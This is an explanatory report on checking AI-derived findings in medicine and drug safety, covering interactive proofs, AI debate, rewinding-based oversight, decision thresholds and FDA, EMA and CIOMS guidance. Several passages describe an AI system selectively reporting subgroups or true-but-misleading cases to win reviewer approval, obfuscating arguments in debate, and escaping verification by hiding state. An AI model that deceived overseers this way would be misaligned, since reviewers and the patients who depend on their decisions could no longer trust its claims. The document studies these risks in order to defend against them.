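The weakness of the argument is that a process is reliable only under certain conditions. Zech's pneumonia network was reliable in the hospitals that supplied its training data. Before relying on that record elsewhere, someone has to judge whether the new hospital is similar enough to the old ones, which is hard without knowing what the network responds to. Aspirin is the same everywhere, but a network's input changes whenever a hospital buys new machines or doctors change their habits. Partial understanding helps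 people make this judgment, even if it doesn't improve accuracy. A laboratory that knows its Alzheimer's test depends on fragment length will know to recheck the test when it changes how it stores blood. Without that knowledge, it would have to keep comparing the test's results with later diagnoses and might discover a problem only after many wrong answers.

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), Eamon Duede argues that the dispute overlooks how scientists often use networks. Philosophers have long distinguished between how someone arrives at an idea and what justifies believing it. If a network only suggests an idea, and people then test it by other means, the network's opacity does not matter. In one of Duede's examples, mathematicians working with the AI company DeepMind trained a network to predict one property of a knot from others, and looked at which inputs mattered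 most. The conjecture they drew from this agreed with several large datasets, but they then found counterexamples. They revised the conjecture and proved the new version, and the proof can be checked without the network.

Duede's distinction fits the slur well. The idea that the slur is a warning sign came from the network, and evidence from real patients has to justify it. Medicine has no equivalent of a proof, so that evidence will always be statistical. The distinction doesn't help with the part of the network's accuracy that the slur doesn't explain. If the network gives a high score to someone whose ECG shows no slur or other known warning sign, the only reason to believe the score is the network's track record, and Durán and Formanek's question about reliability applies again.

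Obermeyer recommends a use that falls between the two. "You don't have to believe the AI at all", he told Scientific American, because doctors can use a high score to decide who should have further tests. Those tests give doctors evidence they can understand. Patients with low scores get no such check. Most of the sudden deaths in the early Swedish results were among people the network had not flagged, so a doctor who was reassured by a low score would be relying on the network where it performed worst.

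## Can a checker with little data verify a claim drawn from far more?

The checks that geneticists, drug regulators and medical researchers use mostly guard against accidental errors. A claimant who wants a particular finding accepted can choose the analysis, the subgroup and the evidence that a reviewer sees. An AI system could learn to do this without anyone intending it if its training rewarded findings that reviewers approved. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a weak party can check the claims of a stronger one that may be lying, and they have recently applied this work to claims about data. They have proved that a checker can verify some claims about enormous datasets with a few dozen records, though other claims take almost as much data to check as to discover.

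### What a dishonest claimant can choose

If a drug has no effect on a disease, and an AI system compares users with non-users in 10,000 subgroups defined by age, sex, region and other illnesses, about 10 of the subgroups will have a p-value below 0.001 by chance. The system can report one of these 10 results and leave out the other 9,999 comparisons. A reviewer who repeats the reported comparison on the same records will get the same p-value.

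As in genetics, the remedy is to test the named subgroup on records the system has never had access to. The reviewer also has to limit the number of attempts, because if the system submits 100 subgroups that stood out only by chance, about five will pass the 0.05 threshold.

A claimant who tells the truth selectively is harder to guard against. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a system that makes only true statements still chooses which ones to make, how to frame them and what order to put them in. Such a system could describe 20 real patients who bled after starting a drug and not mention that just as many people bleed without it.

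Theorists call the party that makes the claim the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. The prover may have far more data and computing power, and the verifier does not trust it. The two exchange messages under fixed rules, and the verifier then accepts or rejects the claim. The rules should have two properties:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept it with high probability, usually at least 2/3.
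- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it with more than a low probability, usually 1/3, whatever the prover says or does.

The verifier can improve on these figures by repeating the exchange. If it runs the exchange 51 times and follows the majority, both kinds of error fall below 1%. Soundness is the more demanding property because it has to hold against every strategy, including ones nobody has thought of.

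### Is there a better rule?

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, applied this framework to rules learned from examples. The prover has a rule, such as one that predicts who will develop a disease, and claims that it is about as good as any rule of its kind. The verifier can draw random examples from the same population, but it can afford far fewer than it would need to learn the rule itself. It should accept only if

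$$\text{error of the rule} \le \text{error of the best rule in the class} + \varepsilon$$

where the class is the set of rules under consideration and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance.

The verifier can estimate the left-hand side alone by trying the rule on new examples. With 10,000 of them, the estimate will be within one percentage point about 95% of the time, whether the rule is a single cut-off or a network with billions of internal numbers.

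The right-hand side is the difficult part because the verifier can't try every alternative rule. A rule that is wrong for 15% of people could be the best available or a poor one. The prover can help by sending evidence that all the alternatives do badly, which Goldwasser and colleagues call a certificate of loss.

For example, suppose the class contains every rule of the form "people whose blood marker is above some cut-off will fall ill". The prover says that 8% of people have a marker below 40 and fall ill, and that another 8% have a marker above 40 and stay well. If both figures are right, every cut-off is wrong for at least 8% of people. A cut-off of 40 or more misses everyone in the first group, and one of 40 or less gives a false alarm for everyone in the second. The verifier only has to check the two percentages, which takes a modest random sample.

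A more complicated rule might use a different cut-off in each of $d$ groups of people, so the prover would have to send $d$ certificates. Learning all the cut-offs takes on the order of $d$ examples, but the verifier can check all the certificates at once using about $\sqrt d$ examples. In the original protocol, the rule that the verifier accepts may have up to twice the best possible error. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives a later result without this factor of two and a limit on what any such protocol can save. If $d$ measures how flexible a class of rules is and $\varepsilon$ is the error tolerance, learning takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples and verification takes at least $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^2$, however helpful the prover is. With $d$ at one million and a tolerance of five percentage points, that is about 400 million examples to learn and at least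 400,000 to verify, ignoring constant factors.

Sometimes the prover's help saves the verifier almost no data. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class in which the verifier must identify which of many possible halves of the population is the rarest, and this takes about as many examples as learning does. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) adds efficient protocols for several more classes, but all the classes with known savings are much simpler than a large neural network.

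In another protocol by Goldwasser and colleagues, the prover can look up any case it likes, while the verifier only has random ones. The verifier asks the prover to look up cases for it and mixes in test questions whose answers it already has, which the prover can't tell from the rest. If one question in ten is a test and the prover lies about 50 answers, its chance of escaping detection is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Negative controls mixed in with real questions would work in much the same way.

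Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that their proofs could make some scientific claims easier to check, including claims about confounding. Suppose a study links playing the accordion to a type of cancer. Accordion players may simply be older than other people, so the study has to show that no rule giving more weight to age, or to other recorded factors, predicts the cancer better. This is a claim about the best rule in a class, and the class can include only rules that use what the database records. A prover might show that nothing in the Danish registers predicts the eye disease better than semaglutide does, but that wouldn't rule out smoking, which the registers don't record.

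### Certificates that anyone can check

Long analyses are especially hard to check because each step depends on earlier results, which is how Dwork and colleagues' simulated analyst made its test data unreliable. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, describe a certificate that the prover publishes once and anyone can check against their own data. It lists the answer to every question in the analysis, such as what share of people over 60 with diabetes have had a stroke. The checker's computer goes through the analysis using these answers, so all the questions are fixed before it uses the checker's data.

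Users need much less data if they fix their questions in advance. By a standard formula, checking one percentage to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,000 records. Checking a million percentages together takes only about 88,000, because the number of records needed grows with the logarithm of the number of questions. When each question depends on earlier answers, the best methods need data that grow with the square root of the number of questions.

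The certificate reduces the data the user needs but not the computing time, since the user's computer has to repeat the steps of the analysis. If the check succeeds, the result holds for the population the user sampled, even if the prover used data from elsewhere. A Danish hospital could therefore check a British result on its own patients, but a hospital in India would learn very little from that check.

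### Proving that two groups differ

Verifying that a pattern exists can take much less data than verifying that none exists. In *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026), each record has one of $k$ possible values, such as a particular combination of diagnoses. The prover knows exactly how common each value is, and the verifier can only draw random records.

Suppose the prover claims that the data are uniform, meaning that all $k$ values are equally common. Chiesa and Gur proved in 2018 that the verifier needs on the order of $\sqrt k$ records to check this, even with a prover's help. If the data really are uniform, the claim describes them completely, so the verifier could work out for itself whatever an honest prover would say. The prover therefore doesn't help, and a verifier working alone needs enough records to see some values more than once. For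 example, 100 random records have a 0.5% chance of containing a repeat if all of a million possible values are equally common, and a 1% chance if only half of them ever occur, so the verifier can hardly tell the two cases apart.

With medical records, $k$ quickly becomes very large. Forty yes-or-no diagnoses have about a trillion possible combinations, so $\sqrt k$ is about a million. The square root also appears in the results on learned rules because the verifier there tests the prover's description of the data. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that the two problems are closely related.

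Now suppose the prover claims that the data are far from uniform. Canonne and colleagues found that the verifier can check this with a constant number of records, however large $k$ is. The protocol is a guessing game:

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin.
2. On heads, it draws a real record from the data. On tails, it picks one of the $k$ values at random.
3. It sends the value to the prover without saying where it came from.
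4. The prover guesses the source, and wins the round if it is right.

If the data are uniform, real and invented values look exactly alike, so no prover can win more than half the rounds on average. Otherwise the best possible chance of winning is

$$\frac{1 + D}{2}$$

where $D$ measures how far the data are from uniform, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap at all. If only half the values occur, and all of those are equally common, $D$ is 0.5. The prover can answer "real" whenever it receives a value that occurs. It will be right about every real record and about half of the invented ones, which is 75% overall.

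The verifier could play 100 rounds and accept if the prover wins at least 63. It would then make the wrong decision less than 1% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. The game uses about 50 real records whether $k$ is a million or a trillion. A verifier working alone would need on the order of $k/\log k$ records to tell nearly uniform data from data far from uniform. For a million values, that is about 72,000 records, ignoring constant factors.

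The game can show that a difference exists but not that there is none, because a prover that can detect a difference can always fail on purpose. A reassuring claim such as "The users of this drug have the same pattern of illnesses as everyone else" therefore takes a lot of data to check. A claim about one named illness is easier to check, because the verifier only has to compare two rates.

Researchers already do something similar when they test a medical AI on scans without telling it which patients are ill. Both the test and the game have the same weakness. If most of the ill patients came from one hospital, a network that recognised hospitals instead of pneumonia would win easily. Winning shows that two sets of records differ, but not that they differ in the way people care about.

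Canonne and colleagues also prove that in one version of the game, the verifier learns that a pattern exists but almost nothing else about the data. This would suit private medical records, but the verifier would not learn what the pattern is.

### When a few random checks are enough

A verifier can also check a small random sample of the evidence. This works if the claim is robust, meaning that it would still be true if a small share of the evidence were wrong. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI systems that make many look-ups or judgments, such as a language model that reads hundreds of pages of company records to decide which laws the company has broken.

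The prover first fixes its answer to every look-up and proves that those answers lead to its conclusion. The verifier then checks some of the answers at random. If the conclusion could be false only when more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers are wrong, the chance that $t$ random checks all miss the errors is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^t$$

The prover must not be able to adjust its answers as the questions arrive. Guan and colleagues prevent this by having the verifier restore the model to the same saved state before each question, so no answer can depend on the other questions. This is possible because people who run an AI model can save its state and restore it later. The method fails if the model can store information somewhere that restoring it does not erase.

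In their experiment, the look-ups went to a weak image classifier that is given six pixels of a handwritten digit and is right 59.4% of the time. The prover's calculation collected the classifier's votes on up to 2²⁶ (about 67 million) different views of one image and reported whether most were for a particular digit. Changing the result would typically have required changing about 31% of the votes. The verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 look-ups, depending on the size of the calculation, to keep the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion. For the largest calculations, the prover did about 60 times as much work as the calculation alone would have required.

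This was an easy case. The team selected images with robust results, and it acknowledges that the verifier could have taken a simple majority vote without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. The prover becomes useful when a calculation does more than count the answers.

Claims about rare events are much less robust. The Danish study found 67 cases of the eye disease among semaglutide users. At the non-users' rate, there would have been about 27. About 40 wrong records out of 424,152 people could therefore have produced the whole unadjusted difference. The table shows how quickly the number of checks grows.

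| Records that must be wrong for the claim to be false | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 31% (the digit experiment) | 9 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 40 in 424,152 (the Danish study) | about 32,000 |
| 50 in 10 million | about 600,000 |

At an error rate of 1%, 500 checks would raise the chance of finding an error to 99%. If a claim rests on 50 records in 10 million, a checker would read those 50 rather than 600,000 files, just as drug-safety specialists read the reports behind a signal. Reading them would expose any cases the claimant had invented, but not any left out.

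Suppose that half of the 10 million people take a drug, and that 50 people in each half develop a disease. A claimant lists all 50 cases among the users but only 25 among the non-users, and concludes that the drug doubles the risk. Every listed case is real, but to have a 95% chance of finding a missing one, a reviewer would have to check about 600,000 randomly chosen non-users. The reviewer could find the omission with much less work by using a separate list of cases, such as a disease register or a laboratory's test results.

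### Sharing the work of grading

Sometimes records are easy to collect but laborious to judge, for instance when a specialist has to look at each scan. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, count these two kinds of work separately. Suppose a company says its model is right for 90% of patients. A reviewer draws 10,000 new patients, the company grades the model's answer for each one, and the reviewer regrades a random 300. If the company has inflated the score by one percentage point, at least 100 of its grades must be wrong, and the 300 checks will find at least one of them about 95% of the time.

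The company's help greatly reduces the number of patients the reviewer has to grade. But Couteau and colleagues prove that it generally can't reduce the number the reviewer has to draw, because a small random sample is too imprecise however well someone grades it.

Their guarantee also depends on the two sides grading almost identically. The margin for detecting a false claim shrinks by twice their average disagreement, so a margin of one percentage point disappears if they disagree about 0.5% of patients. Doctors often disagree about a far larger share of X-rays.

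### Two AI systems on opposite sides

Omitted cases would be easier to find if a second AI system had the same records and a reason to point them out. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, study a verifier with two competing provers, at least one of which is honest. Suppose both provers grade the same 10,000 predictions. If their grades differ, the verifier looks up the right answer for one patient they disagree about, instead of making the 300 checks. The prover that was wrong about that patient is the dishonest one, so the verifier uses all of the other prover's grades.

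The verifier must be able to look up the particular patient in dispute. Canetti and colleagues prove that a verifier that can only draw random patients with known answers needs at least about $1/\eta$ of them, where $\eta$ is the error it can tolerate.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a more general method, debate, in 2018. One AI system answers a question and breaks its argument into parts. A second system picks a part it says is wrong, and the first breaks that part down further. They continue until the dispute is small enough for a person to settle. In a debate about a drug's risks, the second system might challenge the comparison group, then one hospital's share of that group, and finally one patient, who is listed as a non-user but has a prescription for the drug. The person judging the debate only has to read that prescription. If the first system splits each disputed part into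 ten, seven rounds can reach any one of 10 million records.

Debate relies on the assumption that one side argues for the truth. Training two systems against each other rewards each for exposing the other's mistakes, but neither can expose a mistake they share, such as a shortcut both learned from the same X-rays. Guan and colleagues designed their protocol to avoid this assumption, but it can do so only for robust claims.

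A dishonest system can also defeat an honest one by making its argument hard to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and notes that it arose unplanned in earlier experiments on debate. Suppose a system argues that a drug is safe because the risk is normal in each of 1,000 subgroups, but one of the calculations contains an error that is very hard to find. Its opponent may know from the overall totals that the conclusion is wrong, but it has to say which subgroup contains the error and will probably guess wrong.

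Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the opponent does not have to find the flaw. Instead, the opponent estimates the probability that each part of the argument is true. The first system must then challenge one of these estimates as too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part. If neither side can find a flaw, the opponent wins. They prove that an honest opponent can win on average against a false argument, using about as much computation as the system that made the argument used.

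The new rules that provide this protection also reject some true claims. They require an argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion much. The claim that natural selection had made northern Europeans taller was unstable in a similar way, because slight biases in thousands of small effects added up. A judge who insisted on stability would have been right to reject it, but would also reject a true claim that combined thousands of small effects in the same way. Many population-scale patterns may have this form.

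### Judging a summary of what the model learned

Paul Christiano has proposed that people judge a readable summary of what a model learned from its data. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, an essay by Beth Barnes based on work with Christiano at OpenAI, explains the idea with photographs of dogs. In the labelled photographs, every husky is standing on snow. A network could learn to call any dog on a white background a husky, and would then mislabel huskies on grass.

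Under the proposal, a computer searches for a written summary $z$ that explains the labels, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf". Each summary gets a score:

$$\text{score}(z) = \log P(z) + \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, z)$$

The first term is how plausible people find the summary before they see the data. The second adds up how strongly people who believed the summary would expect each photograph $x_i$ to have its actual label $y_i$. People can't judge every candidate summary, so models learn to imitate their judgments. People then use the highest-scoring summary to label some new photographs, and a final model learns to label the rest as they would. The snow rule and the wolf rule fit the original photographs equally well, but the wolf rule scores higher because people find it more plausible.

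Plausibility matters much less when the records are vast. Suppose radiologists think that a rule based on the metal markers in X-rays is a billion times less plausible than one based on cloudy lungs. This lowers the marker rule's score by about 21. If the marker rule improves the second term by an average of only 0.001 per X-ray, it will make up the difference after about 21,000 X-rays, and Zech and colleagues had 158,323. A true but surprising pattern, such as the slur on the heart tracing, could overcome its low plausibility in the same way. People could still read the highest-scoring summary and see that it mentions markers, which would then be the scheme's main benefit.

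It is unclear whether a summary could contain everything a network has learned. On the heart tracings, the feature that people could describe had only about a quarter of the network's predictive power. Barnes points out that a complete description might be impractically long, that searching through possible texts is hard, and that some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. One alternative is to give people the network itself, with notes on what each part detects, but the notes could be wrong. They might, for example, label a snow detector as a husky detector. Barnes describes the whole scheme as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

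### Where the verifier's records come from

All these methods compare the prover's claim with something the verifier trusts, usually records or people's judgment. A proof about records can't show whether the records themselves are biased. Similarly, Goldwasser and colleagues note that a cryptographic proof that a company ran its training program correctly can't reveal that the company used skewed data. Their own method can, but only if the verifier draws its examples from the right population.

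In Meng's polling example, 2.3 million self-selected responses showed 47.5% support for Trump when the true figure was 50%. A verifier that drew random responses from that collection would confirm the wrong figure, even though the proof was sound. A verifier that interviewed 5,000 randomly chosen voters would very probably notice the error, if nearly all of them answered.

A verifier that needs only a small amount of data can collect it more carefully than the prover did. It could examine every patient in the same way, or repeat a laboratory measurement with different equipment. This would help with common conditions, but 1,000 carefully examined patients would probably include no cases of the eye disease linked to semaglutide. Better sampling would not remove confounding either.

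## How much evidence is enough to act on a pattern?

Even a pattern that has passed every available check is only probably real. When a pattern links a drug to a harm, regulators who wait for certainty may leave patients exposed to that harm, but those who act on every such pattern take useful drugs away from people. How much evidence they need depends on how bad each mistake would be, so the same pattern can justify adding a warning label but not withdrawing the drug.

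### A threshold for each action

Let $p$ be the probability that the pattern is real, $B$ the net benefit of acting if it is, and $C$ the cost of acting if it is not. On average, acting is better than doing nothing when $pB$ is greater than $(1-p)C$, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

Suppose a drug prevents 100 heart attacks a year, and a signal suggests that it also causes 300 equally serious cases of liver failure. Withdrawing the drug would bring back the heart attacks, and would prevent the liver failure only if the drug really causes it. A warning label would lead only some users to stop taking the drug. If these are mainly the people with the most vulnerable livers, the warning might prevent 100 cases of liver failure and bring back only 10 heart attacks.

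| Action | $B$ | $C$ | Better than doing nothing if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | 100 − 10 = 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Withdrawal | 300 − 100 = 200 | 100 | 33% |

If the probability is 20%, the warning prevents an average of 10 serious illnesses a year, while withdrawal adds 40. Above 33%, withdrawal is better than doing nothing, but the warning is better still until the probability reaches 45%.

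A p-value doesn't give this probability, which also depends on how plausible the pattern was to begin with. In the earlier side-effect screening example, where one in 100 drug-event pairs was real, about 8% of alerts were correct. With the costs above, such an alert would justify an investigation but not quite a warning.

Now suppose researchers check the alert against health records and find the harm there too. If their method detects 80% of real harms and wrongly flags 5% of harmless drugs, the probability rises from 8% to 58%, enough for withdrawal. But one of the cohort designs that Schuemie and colleagues tested flagged half of the harmless drugs. With that error rate, the same finding would raise the probability only to about 12%, enough for the warning but far too little for withdrawal.

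For some actions, no amount of evidence is enough. If the drug's benefits outweigh the suspected harm even when the harm is real, $B$ is negative and withdrawing the drug is a mistake however likely the harm is. This is probably true of semaglutide for most people with diabetes.

Regulators can also wait for more data. That makes sense only if the new data could change the decision, and patients may be harmed in the meantime. Regulators can add a warning while they wait, then withdraw the drug if the evidence grows. Withdrawing it first is harder to reverse, since drugs rarely return to the market.

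### Rofecoxib

The FDA approved rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. A Merck trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, published in November 2000, found heart attacks in 0.4% of those on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected people's hearts, which would mean rofecoxib had done no harm. The drug's US label did not include the finding until April 2002. Merck withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004, after another trial found almost twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events on the drug as on placebo.

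In December 2004, Peter Jüni and colleagues published an analysis in *The Lancet* that combined the trials of rofecoxib to see when the heart attack risk had become clear. By the end of 2000, there had been 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk was 2.3 times as high on rofecoxib (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.3). The increase was similar whether rofecoxib was compared with naproxen or something else. Other studies suggested that naproxen did protect the heart slightly, but not nearly enough to explain the first trial's result.

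David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated that rofecoxib caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Graham told the Senate that 30% to 40% of the people affected had probably died. The estimate is rough and includes people who fell ill before the end of 2000, so nobody knows how many cases an earlier decision would have prevented. But most of the drug's sales came after 2000.

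Rofecoxib caused about half as many serious stomach and gut problems as naproxen, which was a reason to hesitate before withdrawing it. It was a much weaker reason to delay a prominent warning, which would have let people with heart disease choose another painkiller.

Graham's team had also compared painkillers in the records of 1.4 million members of a Californian health plan. The odds of serious heart disease were 1.59 times as high on rofecoxib as on celecoxib, a similar drug, with a p-value of 0.015. If bias in such studies averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.25, as Schuemie and colleagues assumed for the published literature, the calibrated p-value is about 0.14. That is not significant by the usual standard, but a regulator who did nothing for that reason would be making a serious mistake, because the significance threshold doesn't depend on how many heart attacks the drug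 may be causing.

### A vaccine suspended after two deaths

Japan made the opposite mistake. In 1974, nearly 80% of Japanese children were vaccinated against whooping cough, and the country recorded 393 cases and no deaths. That winter, two infants died within a day of vaccination. The government suspended the vaccine in early 1975 and resumed it two months later, but only for children aged two and older. By 1976, about 10% of infants were getting it. In 1979, Japan had more than 13,000 cases of whooping cough and 41 deaths.

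Some infants die suddenly for unknown reasons, and when most infants receive several vaccinations, a few of these deaths will happen within a day of one by coincidence. In 1991, the US Institute of Medicine reviewed the research and concluded that it did not indicate that the whooping cough vaccine caused sudden infant death. The vaccine did often cause fever, and Japan replaced it with a milder version in 1981.

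By the decision rule, the suspension would have been a mistake even if the suspicion had been correct. Two deaths a year from the vaccine are far fewer than 41 from the disease, so $B$ was negative. Parents did not return when the two-month pause ended, though officials may have expected the pause to do little harm. Any estimate of the harm from a false alarm has to include what people do afterwards.

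### What official bodies ask of AI

The European Union's rules on managing drug safety signals apply however a signal was found. CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) points out that a drug company that uses AI to find signals must still follow them. The rules require only "sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action" before specialists look into a suspected link, which is a low threshold for a step that takes little effort. If the signal still stands after that review, the EMA's safety committee assesses it and can ask the company for more data, recommend a change to the label or start a review that may end in the drug's withdrawal.

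The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), founded by the World Health Organization and UNESCO, published a report in December 2025 that represents a non-binding consensus among regulators, companies and academics. The report recommends matching human oversight to the risk, which depends on how much harm an error could do and whether a person checks the AI's output before anyone uses it. A person may make the decision together with the system ("human in the loop") or check the system's decisions ("human on the loop"). In either case, people should set the required level of performance in advance.

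CIOMS wants systems validated under realistic conditions, on a wide range of drugs, side effects and patients. Because real signals are rare, it suggests test sets that contain more of them than ordinary data. Such a test can show what share of real signals a system catches, but it will exaggerate how often the system's alerts are right, for the same reason that the 399 drug-event pairs did. After deployment, the organisation using the system should keep measuring its performance. It can reduce human checks as the system proves reliable, then restore full review, retrain the system or retire it if problems appear.

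In the United States, FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a framework for deciding whether an AI model is credible enough for a particular use. It has seven steps:

1. Define the question the model will help to answer.
2. Define the model's role and what other evidence people will use.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible.
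5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for this use.

The risk of using a model depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do and how much the decision relies on the model. In one of the FDA's examples, a company wants to use a model to choose which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. The risk is high because the decision relies on the model alone and a mistake could kill someone. In another, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of an injected drug. Mistakes would matter there too, but staff also measure a sample from each batch, so the risk is medium. If a model is not credible enough, the company can collect more evidence about it or rely on it less in the decision.

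Companies should test the model on data independent of its training data, such as records from another health system. If people will use the model's output to make decisions, the company should test the people and the model together. But the FDA also says drug-safety teams generally keep documents about their procedures on file and show them to the agency only on request, for example during an inspection, so outside researchers usually couldn't see them.

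The framework is not binding, and it was still a draft more than a year after the comment period closed in April 2025, according to Henderson, in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*. In January 2026 the FDA and the EMA agreed on ten general principles for using AI in drug development, which are not binding either. By July, the FDA's commissioner and its chief AI officer had both left. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, quotes Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact, as saying that it was unclear who was now leading the agency's AI work. The FDA's drug centre was planning further AI guidance that month, but on software in manufacturing and clinical studies, as Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, reports. A November page by FDA (2026) still describes a regulatory framework for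 AI as a priority. (The page calls AI "super intelligence", as a presidential order now requires.)

These documents ask for evidence about different things.

| Document | What the evidence is mainly about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules on signals | The claim | Do the cases suggest that this drug causes this harm? |
| FDA draft | The model, in one use | How accurate is it on independent data? |
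| CIOMS report | The system and the process around it | Who checks the output, and how closely? |

Evidence about a system helps people estimate $p$ before they look at a particular claim. It can't replace evidence about the claim, because even a good system for finding rare side effects may produce mostly false alerts. CIOMS recognises this and describes formal evaluation in independent data as part of how specialists investigate signals. But following its AI principles or the FDA's seven steps would not by itself reveal that a particular signal was false.

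### Does a human reviewer help?

All this guidance gives human reviewers an important role. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people can check an AI system that knows more than they do. In their first study, 192 people each got four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered each question alone, then questioned the language model GPT-3.5 and answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The team had chosen the questions so that the model's own answer was right for exactly three of each person's four.

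| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 55% |
| The model alone | 75% |
| People after questioning the model | 71% |

People did better with the model than without it, but significantly worse than if they had accepted all its answers. Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. This group was more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but the team had not planned that comparison, and the group was not significantly more accurate overall. The chance of a £6 bonus made no significant difference.

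In the published figures, the reviewers gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model had switched during the conversation to arguing for the right answer. The reviewers also rejected about 103 of the model's 576 correct answers, so they introduced more errors than they removed.

A reviewer's approval provided little evidence. Reviewers accepted about 82% of the right answers and 62% of the wrong ones, so approval raised the probability that an answer was right from 75% to only about 80%. The answers they rejected were still right about 59% of the time. Passing a test on new data would raise the probability from 75% to 98% if real patterns passed the test 80% of the time and false ones 5%.

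This suggests that a reviewer's rejection should lead to a further check instead of overruling the system. The reviewers rejected 23% of all answers, and those contained 38% of the errors. Checking the rejected answers would find more errors than checking a random 23%, but would still miss most errors.

In the second study, people read long answers from GPT-4 and could look for evidence online. Some also received guidance from GPT-4 on what to research, but this gave them no overall advantage. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. A reviewer who becomes more certain of a claim after an hour of checking it may therefore still be wrong.

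These were ordinary people judging models from 2023, and drug-safety specialists should do better on questions about drugs. Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier, more optimistic experiment and found that people had probably helped mainly by knowing things the model did not. They cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, which found that adding a person tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task and worsen them when the AI was better. Specialists' knowledge helps them judge a case report, but they have no comparable knowledge of a pattern spread across a million records. Current models are also much better than GPT-3.5 at producing a convincing argument for such a pattern.

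Organisations can measure how much protection their reviewers add. CIOMS suggests putting simulated false positives into training exercises, which would test reviewers much as negative controls test a statistical method. It also helps if reviewers record their judgment before seeing the system's answer. Otherwise their agreement may partly reflect deference to the system, which would make it a poor reason to reduce checks.

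### Silent trials and randomised trials

Before anyone relies on a predictive model, hospitals can test it in a silent trial. The model makes predictions from live data, but staff don't see them. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened. Tuttle and colleagues tested the Epic sepsis model this way.

A silent trial can expose problems that tests on old records miss. In 2022, Jethro Kwong and colleagues described one at a children's hospital in Toronto, for a model that used ultrasound images to detect blocked kidneys in infants. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The team found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of patients.

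But a silent trial can't show whether acting on the predictions helps anyone. To find out, researchers can randomly choose which doctors or patients get the predictions. In a Taiwanese trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, an AI system read the heart tracings of 15,965 hospital patients and warned some of the 39 doctors when a patient seemed likely to die. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with warnings and 4.3% in the group without. The 95% confidence interval for the relative reduction in risk runs from 1% to 30%, so the benefit could be large or almost nothing. This was a different system from the one that led researchers to the slur on the heart tracing, but researchers could test that one in the same way.

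Accurate alerts don't always help patients. In a US trial published in the *BMJ* in 2021, hospital software alerted doctors when blood tests showed that a patient's kidneys were failing. The alert used a simple rule, and the diagnosis was in little doubt. Among 6,030 patients, 21.3% of those whose doctors got the alert became worse, needed dialysis or died within two weeks, compared with 20.9% of the others. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients died with the alert and 8.6% without it. That difference may partly be chance, since the researchers looked at several subgroups, but it is a good reason not to assume that an alert is harmless.

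Trials like these are impractical for very rare side effects, so regulators usually have to estimate $B$ and $C$ from records.

### Acting on a prediction changes the records

Once staff act on a model's predictions, its apparent accuracy depends on what they do. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients. If nobody acted, 200 of the flagged patients and 90 of the others would become seriously ill. The table shows the AUC that a hospital would calculate from its own records, counting only whether the model flagged each patient.

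| What staff do for flagged patients | Recorded cases among them | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 0.80 |
| Prevent half of the cases | 100 | 0.72 |
| Prevent nine in ten | 20 | 0.54 |
| Order tests that find 100 extra mild cases | 300 | 0.85 |

The model is the same in every row. A hospital that judged it by its AUC might switch it off when it was saving the most people and approve of it when it was mainly leading to more tests.

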